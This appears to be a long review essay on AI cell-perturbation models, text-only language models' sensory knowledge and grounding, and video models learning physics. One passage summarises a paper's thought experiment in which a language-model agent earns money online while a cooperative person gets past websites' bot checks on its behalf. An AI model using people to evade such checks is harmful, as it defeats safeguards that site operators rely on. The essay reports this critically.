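*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep networks, GEARS and CPA. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for this task, so the researchers added a simple layer that turns their output into gene activity. They also asked the developers of all the models to check the code.

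Their first test used data from an earlier experiment, in which other biologists had increased the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes in K562 cells, a line derived from a leukaemia patient. The researchers trained each model on all the single-gene changes and half the pairs, then had it predict the effects of the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits.

They set the networks against two rules that use no data on pairs at all. One predicts that nothing changes. The other, the additive baseline, sums the two single effects:

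ŷ = y_A + y_B − y_∅

Here y_A and y_B are the average profiles of cells with gene A or gene B turned up, and y_∅ is the average profile of untreated cells. The values are logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities.

Suppose two other genes, M and N, have values of 4 and 6 in untreated cells. Turning up A alone gives 5 and 5.5, and turning up B alone gives 4.5 and 5. The additive prediction for turning up both is 5 + 4.5 − 4 = 5.5 for M and 5.5 + 5 − 6 = 4.5 for N. If the experiment gives 5.2 and 4.9, the prediction misses by 0.3 and 0.4. The study's main error measure, the L₂ distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared misses, which is 0.5 here. Predicting no change would have given an error of √(1.2² + 1.1²), or about 1.63.

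Over the 1,000 most active genes, all seven networks had a substantially larger error than the additive rule. The ranking was much the same for other selections of genes, and for Pearson delta, the correlation between the predicted and observed changes from the untreated state. Pearson delta ignores the overall scale of the changes, so a model that predicted exactly half of every true change would get a perfect 1. A shortage of data can't explain why the networks did worse than the additive rule, because they had all the data it had, plus 62 pairs.

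The additive rule can never predict a departure from the sum, so the networks had a chance to beat it there. In the example, M rose by 1.2 where the sum predicts 1.5. Biologists call such a shortfall buffering if it is too large to be noise, and they call an excess over the sum synergy. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a perturbed pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. They counted a model as predicting an interaction when its prediction was far enough from the sum. By that test, no network found interactions better than the rule that nothing changes. The networks rarely predicted synergy and even more rarely predicted it correctly. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary from one perturbation to the next.

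The second test concerned single genes that the models had never seen switched off, in K562 cells and in RPE1, a line from the human retina. One baseline was the mean, which predicts the average perturbed profile whatever the gene. The other was a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y is the table of results, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation, and b holds the row averages. G holds ten numbers for each measured gene, and P holds ten for each switched-off gene. The researchers fit W to the data to set the weight given to each pairing of a number from G with a number from P. None of the deep networks consistently beat the linear model or even the mean.

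Because those lists can come from any source, the linear model allows an unusually clean comparison between kinds of data. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took G from scGPT or scFoundation, which had learned it from millions of cells, the linear model beat the mean but did not consistently beat the same model with lists from the small training set. When they took P from perturbation experiments in the other cell line, it consistently beat everything else. The same method therefore gained more from perturbation data than from far more observational data. This is good evidence for the account under test, but somebody had already switched off the "unseen" gene in the other cell line, so the model was carrying over a known result. It did so best for genes that behave alike in both cell lines.

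### Disputed scores

Some researchers blame the scoring. Many perturbations set off the same general response, such as stress, so a model can score well by predicting that response every time, without predicting anything specific to a particular gene. *Diversity by Design* (2025) calls this mode collapse. It proposes scores that give more weight to the genes that really change, and a training method that penalises collapse. The review article lists several recent benchmarks in which foundation models do better on some measures, and concludes that the question is unsettled.

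This is a fair complaint about the mean baseline. It applies much less to the additive rule, which gives a different prediction for every pair. New scores have not always put the networks ahead either. *Systema*, a framework designed to discount the shared response, found that simple averages performed comparably to GEARS, scGPT and CPA across ten data sets. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) again found the additive rule competitive on pairs, and suggests this is because most pairs interact only weakly. If so, the pairs test reveals little about how well a network can predict interactions.

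The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, turned the dispute into a public contest. According to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, it measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells in which it had turned down 300 genes, released some of the results and asked teams to predict the rest. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions. One score measured whether a prediction resembled the true result for its own gene more than the results for other genes. Another measured whether the model correctly identified which genes became more or less active, and the third was the mean absolute error.

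Almost every model did worse than the baseline on the third score. Falling far below the baseline hurt a team no more than falling just below it, so the leaders ignored that score and worked on the other two. One team showed that a model could improve its score for telling genes apart by exaggerating its predictions. The institute concluded that models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics". The winner, BioMap Research, found that AI alone did not reliably beat ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene responds in the training data, so it fed those statistics to its network. A statistical method with no deep network at its centre took third place.

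The Arc Institute made its 2026 contest harder. According to *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams had to predict the effects of turning genes down in six new cell lines, given only untreated cells and a list of genes for each, though they could train on any data. The institute chose this task because biologists care about many cells that they can't easily experiment on, such as rare or diseased ones. It also raised the number of scores to six to make them harder to game.

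Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, won in November. It credits a new algorithm and its own Billion Cell Atlas, which covers genetic perturbations in more than 200 cell lines. A pharmacy student and one teammate at Cyprus International University came second. The newspaper Yenidüzen reports that they used 222 public data sets from 128 studies and no pretrained model (*UKÜ ekibi Sanal Hücre Yarışması’nda dünya ikincisi oldu*). The top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026).

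That pattern fits the view that records of interventions matter most. It doesn't show how much Illumina's private data helped, because the two leading teams also used different methods. Illumina has a commercial reason to credit its data, and a team of two came second without it.

### More experiments and more kinds of data

The strongest evidence of progress came in December 2026. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that reads a cell as a list of its active genes. They trained it on 564 million cell profiles, then on the results of 15,905 perturbations, including genetic changes, drugs and immune signals, in 235 cell lines. Across 32 test settings, it recovered 49% of what they call the achievable biological signal. Predicting the mean recovered 33%, and the best earlier model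 of similar breadth recovered 31%.

CellGemma therefore beats a baseline that earlier models had failed to beat, though it still misses half of the signal. It was trained on a great deal of interventional data, but it was also trained to predict only how a response differs from the average, so it got no credit for predicting what responses have in common. The comparison with other models can't show how much each of these contributed to the improvement. The researchers also used CellGemma to choose drugs that might make thyroid cancer cells more visible to engineered immune cells. In the laboratory, some of these drugs did so and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, but the effect varied between cell lines.

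Other results from 2026 are less encouraging, especially for unfamiliar cells. *OCCAM* (2026) describes a network that ranked first among five trained models in 8 of 12 comparisons, but in only 5 of 12 when simple baselines were included. None of the five networks was robust when both the cell line and the measuring technique were new. Their mean absolute errors were between 0.14 and 0.20, while predicting the average untreated cell gave an error of 0.014.

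Combining different kinds of data has helped a little. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) compared eleven methods trained on three cell lines and tested on a fourth. A linear model that used a language model's encoding of what is known about each gene reached a Pearson delta of 0.515, against 0.460 for the best deep network. The leading teams in the 2025 contest benefited from protein data, and CellGemma takes networks of interacting proteins and the structures of drug molecules as input. In all these cases, the added data is existing knowledge about genes and drugs, not new measurements of the proteins in the treated cell.

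There is little evidence that measuring several layers of the cell together improves prediction. GenBio AI announced a system in August 2026 that simulates a cell from its DNA through RNA and protein up to the whole cell, and reported that it reproduced how the drug imatinib acts on leukaemia cells. Biologists have understood that mechanism for decades, so reproducing it is a weak test of prediction. Funders hope that richer data will help. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) announces $1.8 billion in funding, data, computing and new measurement technology. The partners want data on the effects of interventions in many more cell types, and microscopes that can image billions of cells in living tissue.

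### A language model that orders experiments

All these models learn from experiments that somebody else chose. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports what happened when OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let a language model, GPT-5, choose the experiments instead. GPT-5 had to lower the cost per gram of a standard fluorescent protein made by cell-free protein synthesis. In this method, the contents of broken-open bacteria, called lysate, make a protein in a test tube from a DNA template.

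It did so by varying the other ingredients, including salts, buffers, sugars, amino acids and the building blocks of RNA. Each plate held 78 mixtures in four copies. Software rejected any design the equipment couldn't carry out. Robots mixed and incubated the rest, then measured how brightly the samples glowed. GPT-5 received the yields as a file, wrote notes on them and designed the next batch. In six rounds over six months, it designed 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. OpenAI puts the project's total at more than 36,000.

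The best mixture made protein at $422 a gram and yielded 3.04 grams a litre, compared with $698 and 2.39 grams for the best published recipe. The inventors of the older recipe reported its yield from their own laboratory, which weakens the comparison. Smith and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with a published recipe rather than with a conventional optimisation program that had the same number of plates.

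By their figures, the old recipe cost $1,676 a litre and the new one about $1,280 (422 × 3.04), a saving of nearly $400. The ingredients that GPT-5 varied, whose cost fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein, account for only about $65 of this. Most of the rest comes from using less lysate and DNA, the two expensive ingredients, which the robots added in the same fixed amounts to every sample. GPT-5 found mixtures that gave a high yield despite the smaller amounts, with help from Ginkgo's staff, who improved both the lysate and the DNA template halfway through.

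People also wrote all the robot protocols, prepared and loaded the materials, and bought the extra reagents that GPT-5 suggested. Before the fourth round, they gave it internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the rival recipe. The results then jumped, but so much had changed at once that nobody can say which change was responsible. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, rightly cautions against crediting AI with all the gains.

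Some of GPT-5's success came from stored knowledge. It designed the first round without any results, and before it saw the rival paper it proposed several of the ingredients that paper's recipe depends on. Its notes also show that a system can run thousands of interventions and still draw a poorly supported causal conclusion. In the last round, the median yield was 0.253 grams a litre in mixtures with spermidine, a cheap additive, and 0.131 in those without. But GPT-5 had chosen which mixtures got spermidine, and they may have differed in other ingredients too. A fair test would add spermidine to half the samples of one mixture and change nothing else. Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible and say they need further experiments.

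The recipe also worked poorly for other proteins. When the team used one of the best mixtures to make twelve of them, only six had yields high enough to show up on a standard gel, though a second test detected nine.

### How much the instruments can see

Better access to experiments helps only to the extent that the measurements are reliable. At first, copies of the same mixture in GPT-5's experiments often differed by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff reformulated the stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Without that work, GPT-5 would have been learning from differences caused partly by pipetting errors.

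Single-cell data has the same problem in a worse form. Cellular Intelligence, a company that builds cell models, announced a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* of more than 2,000 combinations of model, task and noise level, in which performance fell in a regular way as measurement noise rose. Many current techniques capture fewer than half of a cell's RNA molecules, and the researchers conclude that better measurements may be more useful than additional cells for some purposes. The company has a stake in this conclusion, but *OCCAM* offers independent support. In one familiar cell line, its predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with the measured changes, compared with the benchmark's figure of 0.37 for experimental reproducibility. A model at that level has little room left to improve its score, whatever data it trains on.

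RNA is also an indirect record of what a cell is doing. Turbine entered a plain regression model in the 2025 contest, and its paper *How did we get a regression model to the top* calls RNA "only a fingerprint" of the cell's hidden state. Turbine would rather test models on the practical question a biologist wants answered, as CellGemma's developers did with immune cells and tumours.

Access to interventions matters most for cells that nobody has perturbed. In familiar cells, much of the failure to predict the effects of changing pairs of genes came from the methods, since adding the two genes' separate effects gave better predictions with less data. In a new kind of cell, however, the untreated profile may not contain the information needed to predict its response. Linear methods still perform best there. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) reports that one of them, COMPASS, beat GEARS, scGPT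 and State, the Arc Institute's own model, in unseen cell lines. It also introduces a method that predicts the remaining responses in a new line from a few experiments in that line. A system that can order experiments would then be useful for choosing which few genes to switch off first.

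## What text-only models know about colour, touch and smell

RNA counts are an indirect record of a cell, but they are measured from the cell itself. A language model trained only on text has no measurements of lemons, only what people wrote after seeing, tasting and smelling them. Testing what it knows about colour, touch and smell is therefore a good way to find out how much a system can learn about the physical world without any contact with it.

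Researchers can measure how much a text-only model knows about colour or smell. Whether its word "lemon" is about lemons is a separate question, one of intentionality (aboutness), but people often treat poor scores on sensory knowledge as an answer to it.

### Rating words by sense

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' internal arrangement of colour words with CIELAB, a map of colours whose distances roughly match the differences people see. The two arrangements matched better than expected by chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. This suggests that people's descriptions preserve some of the layout of colour vision.

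Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested far more than colour, using norms, which are average ratings of words by large groups of people. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words for qualities such as how pleasant or easy to imagine they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 words from 0 to 5 for how much they experience what the word refers to through each of six senses (the usual five and sensations inside the body) and through actions of each of five parts of the body. The sensory and motor tests used the 4,442 words that appear in both.

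The researchers gave almost the same instructions to four models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also trained on images. When asked how much they experienced a word through the senses, the models answered that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how much humans experience it that way.

The scores are rank correlations, which equal 1 when a model and people put the words in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. GPT-4 reached 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. For sight, an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported 0.76 for GPT-4 and only 0.27 for GPT-3.5.

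People disagree about such ratings too, so it is fairer to compare a model's agreement with one person to that person's agreement with another. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations. A positive number means the model agreed with people less than they agreed with each other.

| What people rated | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | PaLM (text) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
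| Pleasantness | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Hearing | 1.49 | 1.11 | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Sensations inside the body | 1.84 | 0.11 | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| Actions of hand and arm | 1.16 | −0.40 | 2.19 | 1.85 |

The models did no detectably worse than another person in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensory qualities, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. All six successes on the senses and movement were GPT-4's. The paper's title is therefore too strong for GPT-4, the best model tested, which rated sight, touch, taste and inner sensations about as well as another person would but fell short on hearing and smell.

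Movement was the hardest category for OpenAI's models. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe their movements in writing, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Smell is similarly scarce in text. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) had 378 Mandarin speakers rate 3,000 words on sensorimotor dimensions such as sight and smell. Sight was the strongest dimension for 1,409 words and smell for only 19. A simple regression predicted these ratings from numerical codes for the words, derived from text alone, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. It did better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell. Because the regression is so simple, the information must come from the way people use the words.

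### Whether pictures helped

GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 seems to support the idea that training on more kinds of data helps. To test this, Xu and colleagues measured how closely people's ratings on each dimension follow their ratings for sight. Ratings for ease of imagining follow sight closely, for example, while those for taste hardly do. If images were responsible, GPT-4 should have gained most on the dimensions closest to sight, and it did. Closeness to sight explained about 70% of the variation in its gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

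This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much besides images, and OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained either. GPT-3.5 also had trouble with the task itself. In the 2023 version of the study, its four runs barely agreed with each other about sight, scoring 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.72 for GPT-4. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as confirming that models still struggle with the senses, but it also suggests that GPT-4 may not have needed images.

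*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between Meta's Llama Vision models and the text-only models they were built from. Meta added an image component to each text model and trained the result on pictures with text. The paper tested both versions on the same written questions, with no pictures. The smaller vision model got 77.5% right and its text-only parent 68.0%. For the larger pair, the scores were 85.5% and 78.8%. The gap was widest on questions about concrete things, as one would expect if pictures had helped. But the vision models are larger, with 11 and 90 billion parameters against 8 and 70 billion, and had more training of every sort. They also did better on abstract questions, which is harder to explain by their training on pictures.

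A third experiment shows how much poor ratings can understate what a model has learned. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, so training on images was evidently not enough. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. On a separate set of test words, it scored above 0.8 on 7 of the 11 senses and body parts. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56, probably because people rate most words close to zero for taste, which leaves the model little to learn from.

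A list of ratings for some words contains nothing about how the things named by other words look or feel, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. The fine-tuning seems to have taught it to express that knowledge on a scale from 0 to 5. Other results in the paper fit this reading. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings improved the model's English ratings, including its ratings for movement, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. Fine-tuning on the same kind of knowledge in a question-and-answer format barely helped.

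Ratings may also overstate what a model knows, because the question tells it which sense to consider. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models without naming a sense. It repeated an experiment in which people see an abstract noun, such as "justice", and list whatever comes to mind. Coders then sort the answers into sensory and motor experience, emotion and inner states, social matters, and word associations. The best model's pattern of answers had a correlation of about 0.37 with people's, while two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.97. The people had worked in German and the models in English translation, but a second experiment that needed no translation gave a similar result, 0.33 against 0.91.

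When the same 21 models rated 751 nouns on 14 named qualities, the best model scored 0.76, against a human ceiling of 0.89. Larger models gave better ratings, but their lists were no more like people's. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these aspects of meaning when asked about them but, unlike people, do not draw on them unprompted. They expect that more text and larger models will not close the gap.

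The details don't point to a lack of visual data, though. The models mentioned sensory and motor experience about as often as people did, if not always for the same words. They fell short mainly on emotions and inner states, which pictures would not obviously supply. Part of the difference may also come from how companies train assistants, which tend to answer a question about "justice" with something like a definition.

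Nobody has run the equivalent tests for most of the senses. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) propose training models on sounds or smells to see whether they predict human ratings better. They also ask how much sensory experience language already contains. This matters for interpreting the results, because a text-only model may already have learned something about the smell of coffee from text.

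### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if measurements show no difference in how a text-only model and a grounded one represent the same concepts, there is little reason to claim that grounding matters for explaining human behaviour. According to the best-known argument about meaning in machines, however, matching behaviour is not enough.

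The philosopher John Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980. He imagined himself alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. The rulebook tells him which marks to send back in response, going by shape alone, and it is so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle understands none of the conversation. He argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so running a program can't be what makes a system understand. One common answer is that the whole arrangement of man, rulebook and room understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

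Of the replies to Searle, the robot reply is closest to the account under test. It would put the program in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols for "hamburger" connect to hamburgers. Searle pointed out that this already concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where the camera's signals reach him as more marks on paper. Some of the marks he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know that and understands no more than before.

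Searle's argument undermines the view that AI needs a body, though people who hold that view sometimes cite him. If he is right, no amount of sensor data will make a program's symbols be about anything, because the program receives all of it as more symbols. His argument depends on the intuition that if the man following the program's rules inside the robot understands nothing, neither does anything else in the robot. That intuition is hard to trust for a system that would need billions of steps to answer a simple question, since nobody has experience with such a system.

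In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad restated this difficulty as the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find each unknown word defined by other unknown words. Harnad thought the solution was to connect some words directly to the ability to recognise things through the senses. The rest can then be learned from descriptions, so a person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the words "striped horse". The senses are essential on this account, but their role may be small, since only the basic vocabulary needs them. According to *Language writ large*, ChatGPT has no sensorimotor grounding. The paper suggests that some of the apparent coherence of ChatGPT's answers comes from constraints that appear in human language at a large scale.

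The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what speakers intend to convey by them. In their story, two people on separate islands write to each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages without ever seeing anything they describe, then cuts in and answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is.

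The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment fails partly because it has heard only two people. A language model has read many accounts of bears and sticks and can give passable advice about both, so the prediction that a text-only system would fail at this has held up poorly. Good advice could not refute their claim about meaning, though, given how they define it.

### Words that refer without contact

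In their 2023 paper "Do Language Models' Words Refer?", Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that contact with a thing matters less for referring to it than it seems. They draw on the view that what a word refers to depends on more than what is in the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. A model's text comes from that community too. An ant that happens to trace "elm" in the sand has said nothing about trees, but a model produces the word because generations of people have used it for elms. Mandelkern and Linzen think this history may be enough for the model's word to refer.

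It is hard to explain what a word refers to by its history alone, because a tape recorder also repeats words with a history. One version of the theory that Saul Kripke made famous also requires a speaker who picks up a name to intend to use it as the people they learned it from do. Whether a language model intends anything is a question about goal-directedness, and having a model run a shop will test that better than a list of ratings can.

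In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look at the model's internal states instead. They distinguish several meanings of "grounding" and argue that only reference, the link between a representation and the thing it stands for, is at issue here. In their view, an internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and a selection process kept it for that reason. The metal strip in a thermostat meets both conditions, since it bends with temperature and engineers put it there because it does.

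By this standard, learning to predict the next word mostly selects for internal states that track words. But companies also train models on people's judgments of their answers, which can favour states that track whether an answer is true. Mollo and Millière argue that this training can give a text-only model states that are about the world, and that in narrow domains prediction alone may be enough. They conclude that neither a body nor several kinds of data is necessary or sufficient for such states. However, people often rate answers without testing them, as they might rate the cake in Silver and Sutton's example before it is baked, and so reward persuasive answers as much as true ones.

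Chlapanis and colleagues searched two small models for internal features that respond to sensory, emotional and social words. For most qualities, the best features had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. These features carry information about the qualities, but the correlations don't show that training kept them for that reason.

Sensory scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a model's words refer to anything. Someone born without a sense of smell would probably do badly at rating words for smell, and nobody would conclude that her word "lavender" refers to nothing. Conversely, the man in Searle's room could return perfect ratings without, on Searle's view, understanding any of them. Even perfect scores from a language model would show only that it knows what people report smelling, because that is what the researchers asked about.

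### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that symbols need a connection to something outside them but argue that this connection does not require a body. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent meanings that depend on things in an external reality. They define embodiment as being present in physical space, which is narrower than the definition Fellous and colleagues use.

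1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience.
2. Motivation requires ranking some states of the world above others. Symbols alone have no ranking, so it must come from outside them, which makes it a matter of grounding.
3. Prediction does not require grounding, since language models predict text extremely well without it.
4. Understanding causes requires acting and seeing what happens, in an environment with consistent rules. The environment can be digital.
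5. Learning from experience requires the same ranking of states and a way of moving towards better ones. Programs that learn by trial and error do this without bodies.
6. So intelligence requires grounding, and none of its parts requires a body.

The argument depends heavily on the definition in its first step. Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may need a body, but they don't count it as part of intelligence. Anyone who agrees with Benjamin Spiegel that a general system must be able to untie a knot will reject that definition and therefore the conclusion.

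The step about motivation is unclear on how much grounding it requires. Ma and Narayanan write that the reward must be "grounded in real-world utility", but their evidence for the step about learning is programs that mastered chess and Go, where winning has no use outside the game. If a chess program's reward counts as grounded, so does the reward of almost any program that learns by trial and error. If it doesn't count, the games are not evidence for learning with grounding.

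The step about causes claims more than it needs to. As with the two coin machines, a learner can read a reliable record of interventions instead of acting. This weakens the argument that causal understanding requires interaction, and it doesn't support the view that such understanding requires a body.

Ma and Narayanan also believe that interaction overcomes Searle's objection, because an agent that changes the world and sees the results is no longer just handling symbols. This is the robot reply with the internet in place of the robot. Searle's answer to the robot reply would apply here too, and they don't address it.

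Showing that each ability is possible without a body also doesn't show that all four are possible together. A Go program learns from experience and a language model predicts text, but these are different systems. Ma and Narayanan address this with a thought experiment about a language-model agent that has to earn money online. It writes and sells small programs, tracks which ones bring in the most money, tries new ones, and keeps notes in files as a memory. They argue that such an agent, "if implemented optimally", could do tasks as complex as a person could, but that condition assumes much of what they set out to show.

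The agent also has help from a cooperative person, who sets its goals, answers its questions, moves money and gets past websites' bot checks. This person contributes no ideas but supplies a body and a legal identity when the agent needs them. The example supports the view that an agent can do complex work without a body of its own if people will act for it.

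## Models that learn physics from video

If text records too little of the physical world, video is the obvious remedy. A video of a cup falling off a table shows its path, its speed and how it breaks, most of which a written account would leave out. A network can learn from video as it does from text, by predicting the parts it hasn't been shown. Engineers set up that prediction in two main ways.

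### Predicting pixels or predicting a summary

A video generator predicts the frames themselves. Most current generators are diffusion models, which learn to recover clips from versions with random noise added. To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written prompt or an opening frame. A generator that continued every scene correctly would need something equivalent to physics, which is why companies promote these systems as world simulators.

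LeCun thinks predicting pixels is a mistake. According to The Next Web, he argues that no system can predict what will come into view when a camera pans across a room, so one trained to predict every pixel produces a blurry average. Diffusion models have less of a problem with blur because they generate one possible outcome instead of averaging them all, but they still have to invent details that don't matter.

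LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a list of numbers, called a representation, that summarises the missing part. The representation of a falling bottle could record that the bottle will land and splash without recording where each drop will go. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind that LeCun worked on at Meta. Each training step goes as follows.

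1. The software cuts a clip into blocks, each two frames deep and 16 pixels square, and removes some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the remaining blocks into representations.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, takes these representations and the positions of the missing blocks, and predicts the representations of the missing blocks.
4. A second copy of the encoder processes the complete clip. Its representations of the missing blocks are the correct answers.
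5. The training program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the error

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with gaps, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor, Δ marks the missing positions and Ē is the second copy of the encoder. The double bars mean the sum of absolute differences.

The risk in this design is that the system produces its own prediction targets. If the encoder gave every clip the same representation, such as a row of zeros, the prediction error would be zero, but the representation would contain no information about the clip. Researchers call this collapse. Pixel prediction avoids it because the pixels are fixed in advance.

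Assran and colleagues use two measures to prevent collapse. The training program never adjusts the second copy to make its answers easier to predict, and the copy's weights are a running average of the encoder's past weights, so its answers change slowly. The row of zeros would still have no error, but these measures make training unlikely to end up there.

V-JEPA 2 was trained on 22 million samples, including more than a million hours of video, most of it from YouTube. Going from 2 million to 22 million samples raised the encoder's average accuracy on six recognition tasks, such as telling one kind of dive from another, by 1.0 percentage point. For a network of the same size, filtering the YouTube video to resemble standard research collections gave a gain of 1.4 points over unfiltered video. This is another reason to distrust LeCun's comparison of bytes, since choosing the video well raised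 accuracy at least as much as using eleven times as many samples.

### Inside and outside the training range

A network can learn to recognise a dive without learning how things fall, so Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested directly whether video generators learn physics. They used a simulator to make videos of a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball thrown sideways and falling. They trained video generators from scratch on up to 3 million of these videos. In the test, each generator received the first three frames of a video, which are enough to work out each ball's speed, and had to produce the rest.

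The generators were almost perfectly accurate when the speeds and sizes were within the training range. The largest one had a velocity error of 0.012 for the rolling ball, close to the measuring software's error of 0.010 on the true videos. Outside the range, the same generator's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a medium-sized generator, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

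Further tests suggested that the generators were copying the closest examples they had seen. A generator trained only on slow and fast balls tended to speed up or slow down a medium-speed ball to match its training videos. When Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap between slow and fast, the generator handled most of the missing speeds correctly. Another generator, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a blue square. This kind of change occurred in all 1,400 tests.

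A missing kind of data can't explain the failure on the rolling ball, because the rule is just that the speed stays the same, and the three frames show the speed. But a network can fit films of balls within one range of speeds without learning a rule that holds outside it, just as the orbit model could fit perfect ellipses without learning about gravity.

The test is also harsher than most real use, because ordinary training video shows objects at a great many speeds. In real use, a generator more often has to handle new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues tested this with scenes that each contained four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, which makes 70 possible combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing. People judged 67% of the test videos physically implausible when the generator had trained on 6 combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30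 and 10% when it had trained on 60. They recommend more varied data over simply more data. That is plausible, but the number of training videos also rose tenfold in this experiment, so it can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

### Telling possible from impossible events

Psychologists study what babies know about objects by showing them events that should be impossible and timing how long they look. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for AI, using realistic computer-generated videos in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls along a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should change direction and can't carry straight on. Without the brick, it can carry straight on but can't suddenly change direction, so a system can't pass by learning that one kind of movement is always wrong. The videos test whether a system expects objects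 to keep existing when out of sight, keep their shape, move without jumps, and not pass through each other.

The researchers measured the surprise of video-prediction networks by their prediction error. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that this assumes a network whose predictions follow real physics will have a lower error on possible events than on impossible ones.

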